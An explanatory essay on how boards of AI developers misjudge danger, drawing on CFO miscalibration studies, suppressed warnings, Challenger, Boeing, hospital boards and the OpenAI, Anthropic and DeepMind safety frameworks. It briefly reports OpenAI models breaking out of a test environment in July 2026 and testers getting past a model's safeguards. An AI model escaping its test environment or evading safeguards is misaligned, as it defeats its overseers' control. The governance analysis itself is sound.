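"Managerial Miscalibration" examines 13,346 forecasts in which chief financial officers (CFOs) gave a low and a high figure for the S&P 500's return over the next year. The range between the two figures was supposed to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but it did so only 36% of the time. Returns fell below the low figure about 31% of the time and above the high figure about 33% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. A range covering 80% of yearly returns since 1950 would have been 42.2 points wide, which the CFOs could have calculated from public records.

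The 36% is less precise than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answered in a given quarter was predicting the same return. One crash could make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once. After allowing for this, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error at 7.8 percentage points, so the long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 52%, still far below 80%. Only 5% to 8% of the people invited to each survey replied, but there was no sign that the worst-calibrated were more likely to reply.

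Leaders can be visibly worried and still underestimate how bad things could get. When markets were turbulent, the executives widened their ranges, mostly by lowering the bottom figure, but not by enough. The result fell within their ranges only 23% of the time in the more turbulent half of the quarters, compared with 51% in the calmer half.

Executives also seem overconfident about subjects they know well. In 2007, Ben-David and colleagues asked finance chiefs to give similar ranges for the returns on their own companies' investments. Those most certain about the stock market were also most certain about their own projects. The spread they expected was about a seventh of the spread in public companies' returns on capital. This comparison is rough because nobody could check how the projects turned out.

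Companies whose finance chiefs were more miscalibrated also invested somewhat more and carried more debt. The researchers couldn't tell whether the finance chiefs caused this or aggressive companies hired people like them.

Excessive certainty is also common among people who aren't executives. Students in laboratory experiments do about as badly as the finance chiefs, and Ben-David and colleagues cite studies that found the same kind of error in doctors, nurses and engineers. Internal risk specialists probably make it too. Excessive certainty therefore can't explain why directors would rate a danger lower than specialists do unless directors are more prone to it. A safety researcher may also be too certain that a model is dangerous.

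### What narrow ranges do to small probabilities

A seemingly small error in the width of a forecast range can cause a very large error in the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose, for example, that forecasting errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the executives' central estimates are right.

On a bell curve, 80% of results fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, and 36% fall within 0.47. An executive whose 80% range holds only 36% of results is therefore assuming a standard deviation about 37% as large as the true one (0.47 divided by 1.28). A loss that the executive considers a 1-in-1,000 event is 3.09 of these assumed standard deviations from the middle, but only about 1.14 true ones. The actual chance of a loss at least that bad is about 13%.

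| Chance the executive gives a bad result | True chance in the illustration | How many times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 130 |

The first row matches the survey, in which returns fell below the 1-in-10 figure about 31% of the time. The other two rows are extrapolations, because nobody asked the finance chiefs about events that rare.

Applying the 13% to AI would be a mistake. If every release that a board considered a 1-in-1,000 risk really had a 13% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 30 releases safely would be less than 2%. Stock returns also have a long public history and can take any value, while an AI disaster either happens or doesn't, and there may be no past cases to learn from. A director asked about a disaster gives a single probability, not a range that could be too narrow.

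Being too certain about a yes-or-no event means ignoring the chance that one's own reasoning is wrong. In the release decision described at the start, the expected loss outweighed the gain once the chance of disaster passed 0.5%. Suppose a director's analysis gives 0.1%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the analysis is flawed and the true figure is 5%. The overall chance is nine-tenths of 0.1% plus one-tenth of 5%, or 0.59%. A director who allows for this possible error would reject the release, while another who read the same analysis and relied only on its 0.1% estimate would approve it.

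### Learning only from what has happened

Feedback is the usual remedy for poor calibration. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the survey and followed individual chief financial officers from one forecast to the next. Over the longer period, the executives' forecasts and the actual market returns both averaged 5.0% a year, so as a group they weren't too optimistic about the market. But they were too certain, and this hadn't improved. From late 2011 on, the actual return fell within their forecast ranges only 24% of the time.

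Individual executives did learn a little. Those whose range had missed the result widened their next one by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 12.3. Those whose range had contained the result narrowed their next one by about 5.6 points. Some of this change may not be learning, because an unusually wide range is more likely to contain the result, and a person who gives one will probably give a more typical range next time anyway.

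If executives widened their ranges by 2 points after each miss, they would need about fourteen misses in a row to reach the 41 points that past returns justified. In practice they would need more, because they widened their ranges by 3 points after a first miss but not at all by the ninth. Those who started out most miscalibrated learned the least, widening their ranges by about 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for the best calibrated. Boutros and colleagues attribute this to strong beliefs, since people who are already sure give little weight to one more surprise.

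This is discouraging for anyone forecasting harms that have not yet happened. The finance chiefs learned every year whether their forecasts were right, and a wrong forecast did them no harm. Directors who underestimated the risk of an engineered epidemic would first learn of their mistake when the epidemic happened. Until then, every release that goes well looks like a correct forecast, and directors who react as the finance chiefs did will grow more certain. A few dozen safe releases justify some extra confidence, but very little.

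People can learn more from milder failures, provided somebody has made a forecast beforehand. Before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, its directors could have written down how likely they thought such an escape was. A low estimate would have been a recorded miss, like those that forecasting tournaments collect. Without a written estimate, directors can easily come to believe that they expected the incident all along.

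### Whether boards share the problem or restrain it

These findings are all about executives, but many directors are current or former executives, so some of them probably bring the same overconfidence to the board. A group can correct its members' errors when the errors differ. But if seven directors all give ranges that are too narrow, averaging them produces another narrow range.

In *Overconfident CEOs as Outside Directors*, Guo, Huang and Lu measured overconfidence in directors themselves. They checked how directors who were top executives elsewhere had handled the stock options in their own companies. Among large and mid-sized American companies from 1998 to 2006, those with more overconfident directors spent more on research and development. The extra spending produced more patents only if the chief executive was also overconfident or the industry was an innovative one.

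Guo and colleagues argue that overconfident directors cause companies to do more research, which suggests that a board can encourage a bold chief executive as well as restrain one. Part of their case relies on the number of overconfident directors in a company's home state, which they assume is connected to the company's research only through its own board. That assumption is doubtful, because a state like California could have both bold executives and inventive companies for other reasons. They also had to count directors as not overconfident if their data had no executive record for them, which would include most professors and former officials.

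The best evidence that boards can restrain overconfident executives comes from a change in American law. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required listed companies' audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. New stock exchange rules also required most of the board to be independent. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) compared companies before and after these changes. Before the changes, overconfident chief executives invested more aggressively than their peers. Afterwards they cut investment, took less risk and paid out more in dividends, and their takeovers and companies performed better.

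Banerjee and colleagues found no such changes at companies that had already met the new requirements. Without this comparison, the changes could have been due to the end of the technology share boom, when many companies were becoming more careful. The law also raised the penalties for fraud and made executives certify their accounts, which might have made some of them more cautious. But those provisions also applied to the companies that already complied, so the changes to boards are the more likely explanation. The published version, *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (2015), therefore emphasizes independent boards.

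Other findings suggest that board independence helps only under some conditions. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study by Kolasinski and Li in which a strong independent board made an overconfident manager less likely to buy another company. But in Malmendier and Tate's data, boards with more chief executives of other companies did not reliably weaken the link between cash and investment. Outside directors who think like the chief executive may do little to restrain that person's decisions.

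Malmendier and Tate point out that paying executives in shares is also unlikely to solve the problem. An overconfident chief executive already believes that the plan is good for shareholders, so owning more shares gives them no reason to reconsider it. The option holder described earlier, by contrast, understands the odds and gambles because somebody else bears the losses.

Lawsuits may have more effect. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, found that shareholders were more likely to sue overconfident executives, and that overconfident chief executives appeared to moderate their behaviour after being sued. Like the finance chiefs, they seem to have adjusted after something went wrong.

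In all these studies, the board was protecting shareholders from a bad investment. None tested whether independent directors stop a plan that would benefit shareholders but endanger the public. A director can be fully independent of the chief executive, still consider only the company's losses, and so may oppose a wasteful takeover but approve a dangerous release.

### The case for overconfident leaders

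Boards may not want to restrain overconfident chief executives very much. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2010) found that between 1993 and 2003, companies with such executives spent more on innovation and obtained more patents, even for a given research budget. Their patents also received more citations. The companies' returns were more volatile, but their sales, profitability and market value were no lower. Overconfident chief executives outdid their peers only in innovative industries.

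In Galasso and Simcoe's model (*CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, 2010), chief executives innovate partly to prove their ability, and those who underestimate the chance of failure are more willing to try. The model predicts that overconfidence increases innovation especially in competitive industries. Frontier AI is both innovative and competitive, so it is the kind of industry where overconfidence should increase innovation most.

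Companies also seem to promote overconfident people. In Goel and Thakor's model (*Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, 2008), a board that cares only about the company's value is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one. Most managers are more cautious than shareholders would like, and some overconfidence offsets that. Too much lowers the company's value, and the board then fires the chief executive. *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014) found that overconfident senior executives were more likely to become chief executive.

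In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfident chief executives also spend too little on gathering information. At an AI developer, that could mean too little safety testing, because a leader who is already sure of the result sees little point in paying for another test. The board would then receive weaker evidence about the danger as well as an optimistic account of it.

The argument for tolerating overconfidence depends on who loses money when a project fails. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of earning $150 million. It would earn $15 million on average, a profit of $5 million, but a cautious manager might refuse it because it fails nine times out of ten. An overconfident manager who believes the chance of success is 30% will go ahead, and shareholders who own many such projects will benefit from the mistake.

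Now suppose the project also carries a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 million, which turns the average profit of $5 million into a loss of $5 million for society. The company would still file its patents and, in most years, report good results. It would count as a success in the studies of innovation, because they measured patents, sales and market value. Damage to outsiders would appear in those figures only if the company had to pay for it.

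## How warnings weaken on their way to the top

A director can underestimate a danger without being overconfident. The finance chiefs could consult decades of public stock returns and still gave ranges that were too narrow. A director of an AI developer, by contrast, mostly relies on what employees and executives choose to pass on. If they leave out the bad news, the director may reason well from the reports and still underestimate the danger.

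### Why people keep bad news to themselves

People are more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news, even when the news isn't their fault. Psychologists call this the mum effect. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found it in a 1970 experiment that, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed to exclude the more obvious reasons for silence, such as a past quarrel with the recipient or an expected punishment.

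*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes a field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People who found them returned more of the cards that carried good news for the recipient, but only when the message was important. This pattern did not appear in Madrid. The finders had no boss or career to worry about, so people may hold back bad news even when nobody would punish them for it.

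People seem even more reluctant to share bad news when they have to tell a superior. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites several older studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. Ambitious employees and those who distrusted their supervisor seemed to do this most, though the findings were inconsistent.

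Milliken and colleagues then interviewed 40 full-time employees about speaking up at work. The employees were taking part-time MBA classes at a large urban university and worked in finance, consulting, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they definitely were not.

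Most people gave more than one reason for staying silent. Thirty per cent feared being labelled a "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on, and 25% thought speaking up would make no difference. Fewer (22.5%) feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20% worried about harming or embarrassing somebody else. Staff would therefore still have several reasons to keep quiet even if their company successfully banned retaliation.

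Some of the silence was about the kind of problem a safety team might find. Thirty-five per cent of interviewees had held back about faults in how their organisation worked or ideas for improving it. A man at a non-profit said staff generally didn't tell the people in charge of a project about holes in the research. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. A manager therefore can't count on one employee to report what another leaves out.

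The 85% is a share of people, not of warnings, so an employee who held back once and spoke up a hundred times counts the same as one who never spoke up. The volunteers also knew the study was about speaking to superiors, and that topic may have attracted people with a grievance.

Three studies by Elizabeth Morrison and two colleagues, described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in employees' silence. Anderson and Galinsky's experiments suggested that feeling powerful makes risks look smaller. If both effects occur inside companies, the people at the top will tend to underestimate dangers, and the people below will be less likely to correct them.

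### What a board can conclude from silence

No one appears to have measured how many serious concerns reach the board of an AI developer, but even small losses at each layer of management can compound quickly. Suppose a tester's concern has to pass through four managers in turn, and each passes on 80% of the serious concerns they receive. The chance that it reaches the board is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The board would therefore never hear about most serious concerns, even though every manager passes on most of the ones they receive.

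Suppose a director starts with a 20% suspicion that a new model has a serious problem, and then hears nothing. Out of 100 such models, 20 have a serious problem, and the board hears about 8 of those but not the other 12. The remaining 80 have no serious problem, and we can assume that nobody reports one. The board therefore hears nothing about 92 models, and 12 of those, or about 13%, have a serious problem.

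Silence should lower the director's suspicion from 20% to about 13%. A director who trusts the chief executive to pass on 80% of serious concerns, but forgets that those concerns must first get through three other managers, would wrongly lower it to about 5%.

A second source of information makes silence more reassuring. Suppose the head of internal audit also meets the directors in private, and independently finds and reports half of all serious problems. If the directors hear nothing from either source, their suspicion should fall to about 7%. But the second source adds little if the auditor learns about problems only from the same managers.

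Managers can also soften a warning without dropping it. In the test report described earlier, professional testers got around a model's safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts. A team leader might write that the safeguards stopped 98.5% of attacks, a vice-president might write that they performed well, and the board might read only that testing is complete. All of these could be true, but only the testers' figure would prompt a director to ask what happens when an attacker keeps trying.

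The same thing can happen to a number. If a tester puts the chance of disaster at 2% and each of four managers halves it, the board will read 0.125%. In the example at the start, releasing the model was a mistake if the chance of disaster was above 0.5%. The managers would have reversed that decision, even though each of them only halved the estimate.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000,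 NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines, which did not cause the accident, would make a mission fail.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
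| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers disagreed with each other as well as with the managers. Marshall's estimate was about 33 times higher than Rocketdyne's, which was only 10 times higher than management's. Rocketdyne's engineers were judging their own company's product, which may have made them more optimistic.

Silence explains only part of the managers' confidence, because they also explained away failure figures they knew. A range safety officer had found that of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used as the Shuttle's boosters, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature designs might fail 1 time in 50, and that even with special care a rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials dismissed the flight record because those rockets carried no crew, and said that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily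 very close to 1.0".

Feynman asked for the estimates because Challenger had been lost, so later flights are a fairer test of them. The Shuttle flew 110 more times, and one of those flights, Columbia's in 2003, ended in the loss of the Shuttle. The chance of at least one loss in those flights would have been about 1 in 900 at the managers' figure and about 67% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. One loss is too few to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 300, and NASA had made the Shuttle safer by then, but the managers' figure looks far too low.

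Challenger's fatal fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals that were supposed to stop hot gas escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. The gas had eroded seals on earlier flights, once through a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

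NASA's written standards also became looser. The engine rule had required two samples to each run without failure for twice as long as the time NASA wanted to certify. For one set of turbine blades, NASA allowed 1,375 seconds at full power, even though inspectors had already found cracks at that running time. It then defended the limit by counting a blade as failed only if it broke completely. A senior official who heard that the blades met the certification criteria might not have known how much the criteria had changed.

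The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Staff would notice something the design had not predicted, analyse it and decide that the risk was acceptable. That decision then became the standard for judging the next surprise. Vaughan found that engineers as well as managers took part, and that they were mostly following the rules. A warning can therefore weaken among the people who know most about it, before any manager can hold it back.

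Managers held back a warning the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because they feared that cold weather would stop the seals from working. Their managers overruled them. The presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know the engineers were still opposed.

The optimists in the Challenger case were managers and executives at NASA and its contractor, not company directors. The case was also chosen in hindsight, since few people outside NASA would have heard of the O-rings if Challenger had landed safely. Vaughan argued that the danger signs looked much weaker and more routine at the time than they did after the accident.

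### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then required the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to appoint experts to review Boeing's safety management. Their findings are in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (2024).

Between March 2023 and February 2024, the panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. It also conducted over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with employees of Boeing and the regulator. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to senior executives and included one director.

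The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing described safety as its foundation, but the panel found no objective evidence of a commitment to match. Many employees could not explain the company's safety culture programme or its purpose. The two sides disagreed about whether the programme worked, but the panel did not report how likely either side thought another crash was.

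Employees also had reasons to fear retaliation. The managers who decided their pay, promotions and discipline could also be the ones investigating their safety reports. Over 1,000 Boeing employees inspect work or approve designs on the regulator's behalf, which sometimes means refusing something the company wants. Some of them reported that after somebody raised concerns about interference, their leaders' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they hadn't requested. Boeing had reorganised this group to protect its independence. The panel thought the new structure was better but still allowed retaliation through pay and furloughs.

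In 2019 Boeing launched a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems. But managers did not consistently enter these concerns into the company's safety management system, so anyone who relied on the system's totals would have missed some of them. The panel also could not verify that anyone resolved the concerns systematically. Employees did not always learn what happened to their reports, which could easily convince them that reporting was pointless, as a quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed believed.

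After the crashes, Boeing's board set up a permanent committee to oversee safety, and the company later appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. But Boeing measured its safety training by how many employees had completed the course, not by whether they had become competent. Even from a 100% completion rate, directors would have learned very little about how safely people worked.

At Boeing, senior management was the more confident side. The panel interviewed only one director, so its findings can't show what the board believed. This case was also chosen in hindsight, since Congress ordered the review after the crashes, and the panel acknowledged that quality problems that emerged during its work had added to its concerns. The panel did not publish how many people gave each answer or compare Boeing with another manufacturer, so it is hard to tell how unusual Boeing was. On the other hand,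 some employees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

### Hospital boards and their own scores

Hospitals offer better evidence about directors. Researchers could compare what board chairs believed with how their hospitals performed, and they chose the hospitals for reasons other than a disaster.

Jha and Epstein surveyed the board chairs of American non-profit hospitals for *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (2010). They randomly selected 1,000 of the 3,410 hospitals that had national scores for treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, taking extra hospitals from the top and bottom tenths, and 722 chairs replied (HealthLeaders Media, *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern*, 2009). No chair of a low-performing hospital rated its performance as worse than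 the typical American hospital's.

Staff hiding bad news can't fully explain this, because the scores were available outside the hospitals. Many boards weren't looking closely. Quality of care was on the agenda of every board meeting at 63% of the hospitals, and financial performance at 93%. James Reinertsen, a consultant and former hospital chief executive, said that boards tend to assume quality is already good and concentrate on business matters (quoted in O'Reilly, 2009, *Quality of care low on hospital boards' priority list*).

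Boards of high-performing hospitals paid more attention to clinical quality. Sixty per cent of their chairs said that it counted in judging the chief executive, compared with 30% at low-performing hospitals. Jha and Epstein could not show that this attention improved care. HealthLeaders Media points out that a good chief executive might be responsible for both the attention and the better care.

In a 2012 survey in the Australian state of Victoria, virtually all the board members who answered likewise believed that their health service was as good as the typical one in the state, or better. Duckett, in *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?*, calls this a "mathematical impossibility" and concludes that managers were giving boards inadequate information. However, nearly all hospitals could be as good as the typical one if most performed about equally well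 and a few performed very badly. The American survey avoids this problem because it identified the low performers by their scores.

Jha and colleagues later surveyed hospital board chairs in England, and 132 of 171 replied. Like the American chairs, they greatly overestimated how well their hospitals performed, even though they had more expertise in the quality of care and spent more of their time on it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Hospital boards need more focus on quality of care*, 72% of the English chairs called patient safety or clinical effectiveness the top priority for board oversight, compared with 31% of the American chairs.

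An AI developer may therefore need to do more than add safety experts to its board. Duckett recommends giving hospital boards about 70 additional measures of safety and quality, with trends over time. Similarly, an AI developer might show its board how often outside testers got past its safeguards and those of its rivals, though this would work only for common failures.

The hospital surveys are strong evidence that directors can be too optimistic about their own organisations, but they don't show that directors were more optimistic than the hospitals' own specialists, because the researchers surveyed only board chairs. Doctors and nurses at a low-performing hospital might also have thought it was typical.

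### Warnings that came to nothing

After a disaster, investigators can often find someone who predicted it. They seldom look for similar warnings about projects that went well, so histories of disasters make ignored warnings look more reliable than they were.

Suppose an industry runs 1,000 projects and 10 end in disaster. Staff gave serious warnings before 9 of those disasters and on 300 of the 990 projects that turned out fine. A historian who studied only the disasters would find that staff had warned of 90% of them. Yet only 9 of the 309 projects with a warning, or about 3%, ended in disaster.

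These warnings would still be valuable. A project with a warning would be about 20 times as likely to end in disaster as one without. The 3% chance of disaster after a warning is also well above the 0.5% tipping point in the release decision, so a board should act on the warning even though it will usually be a false alarm.

False alarms can also be dangerous. In July 1985, six months before the accident, one of Challenger's main engines shut down on the way to orbit because faulty sensors showed that it was overheating. When a sensor on a second engine also began to fail, flight controller Jenny Howard had the crew override the automatic shutdown, which could otherwise have turned off that engine too. The Shuttle reached orbit, and the crew completed the mission.

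A warning can also reach the top quickly and turn out to be wrong. In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Within two months, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The government stopped the programme that December after some vaccinated people developed a rare paralysing illness. Vaccination may still have been a reasonable gamble, since nobody knew in March that the virus would not spread.

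A manager who stops a weak concern from reaching the board may therefore be doing a useful job. Suppose employees raise 100 serious-sounding concerns in a year, only 5 of them real, and each of four layers of management passes on 80% of the real concerns and 50% of the false ones. The board would hear about 8 concerns, 2 of them real. It could investigate 8 much more thoroughly than 100, and a quarter of them would be real instead of a twentieth. But it would not hear about 3 of the 5 real concerns.

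Filtering warnings saves time but misses some dangers, so how much managers should filter depends on how bad those dangers are. The time saved might justify missing three faulty billing systems, but not three chances of an engineered epidemic. Managers who learned how much to filter at an ordinary software company may therefore filter too much at an AI developer.

Most companies can't measure how well their managers filter concerns, because concerns dismissed in conversation leave no record. The Boeing panel recommended that the company document and track safety concerns that employees raise informally. An AI developer that did the same could count, a year later, how many of the concerns its managers dismissed were justified.

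## Rules on who can stop a release and what the board is told

A company can decide in advance which test results managers must report upward, who receives them and who makes the final decision, instead of leaving each manager to choose which warnings to pass on. The leading AI developers have done this in their safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangers they test for and what safeguards those dangers trigger.

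If testers discovered that a new model could find unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems and exploit them without human help, the three main developers would each follow a different process.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the testers' results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. The group decides whether the model's capability is High, meaning that it significantly increases an existing danger, or Critical, meaning that it creates a new kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. A second report covers the safeguards and the risk that remains with them in place. The group can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

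OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms. A safety researcher in the group can therefore object on the record but can't stop a release, and needs the leadership's approval to serve another term.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, reverse a decision or order a different one. OpenAI (2025) describes this as authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. But the framework guarantees the committee only "visibility into processes". It sets no deadline for telling the committee about a Critical result, and the chief executive can go ahead without the committee's consent. The committee could therefore hear about a decision too late for reversing it to make much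 difference.

The committee gained power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change after OpenAI made a set of commitments to them. The committee is part of the Foundation's board and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own rules would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

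That last undertaking addresses one of the four disagreements described at the start, over whose losses count. A director may no longer approve a release on the grounds that most of the damage would fall on strangers. But the undertaking can't change how likely a director thinks the damage is, and one who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% instead of 1% could still vote for release in good faith.

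OpenAI's procedure may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The old version still applied on 1 September, when, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company gave a model its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The rules, which OpenAI was still writing, would move the first big decision from release to training, when less money depends on a launch date.

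Procedures also need people to do the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### Anthropic's scaling officer and Google DeepMind's councils

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months on its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Specialists draft each report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the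 staff's feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the directors.

Anthropic's directors therefore normally hear after the decision, but they get more than a summary. If a tester thinks the report plays down a danger, that criticism should reach the board along with the report, which makes it harder for managers to soften a warning. The board could still order a model withdrawn after release, since Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, but that wouldn't undo any harm already done.

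The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report in one case, when a particular argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The argument is that AI is imposing a high risk on the world, but Anthropic's own models add little because rivals' models would impose most of that risk anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the first version of the policy with this structure, describes the extra approval as a commitment for special cases.

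It makes sense to require board approval when the argument that rivals are worse plays a "major" role, since a company in a race can nearly always make that argument. But the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer whose approval would otherwise be enough may also decide whether the role was major and the board has to approve. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, but the clause doesn't require a board vote.

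Anthropic can also release a model between two Risk Reports. If a new public model is significantly more capable than any whose dangers the company has analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, but the rule about notifying directors applies only to Risk Reports. The older policy was stricter on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the May 2025 version, under which the Trust received the decision and the evidence before deployment.

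The officer's independence is also questionable. In October 2024, Anthropic passed the post from one co-founder to another. The officer approves releases and checks whether the company follows its own policy, jobs that Campos and colleagues would give to different people. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer belongs to the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which challenges them.

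Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three that might review the response to a dangerous result: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The September 2025 version allows general release only after the appropriate governance function finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

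Executives and senior scientists have led the two DeepMind councils, so these are management committees, not board committees. Stelling and colleagues credit the framework with aiming to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety, but they found almost nothing in it about oversight by directors. Alphabet's board can question and overrule its executives, but nothing in the framework ensures that it would know when there was something to ask about.

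| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the danger | Testers, then the Safety Advisory Group | Internal specialists, with feedback from other staff | Testing and safety teams |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A management review body |
| Who can overrule | The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee | The board, which must approve some Risk Reports along with the Trust | No one named in the framework |
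| When directors learn | No fixed time | Normally after a Risk Report's approval | No fixed time |

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI developers on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% (never mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the first scores for governance, which covers who decides and who checks them. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

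The median developer scored 18% overall and 20% on governance. Anthropic scored highest on both, with 34% overall and 49% on governance. The table gives the governance results for the three developers whose procedures are described above.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Staff who can challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
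| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| An oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| Governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% |

OpenAI has a powerful board committee and a standing panel of advisers but no risk officer, while Anthropic has a risk officer and a Trust but no dedicated board committee. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having a risk officer, and seven scored 10% or less for having people who can challenge management. A company that copied the best existing rule on every governance point would score 75%, so most of the rules a company lacks already exist at another company.

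OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 75% on reporting to senior management and the board. Anthropic's reports went to the board and the Trust, while OpenAI got its score for reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which is a group of employees. Amazon scored 50% for telling a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and the lawyers, who are all part of management. Because the scores count reports to employees and managers, they are too high as a measure of what directors hear.

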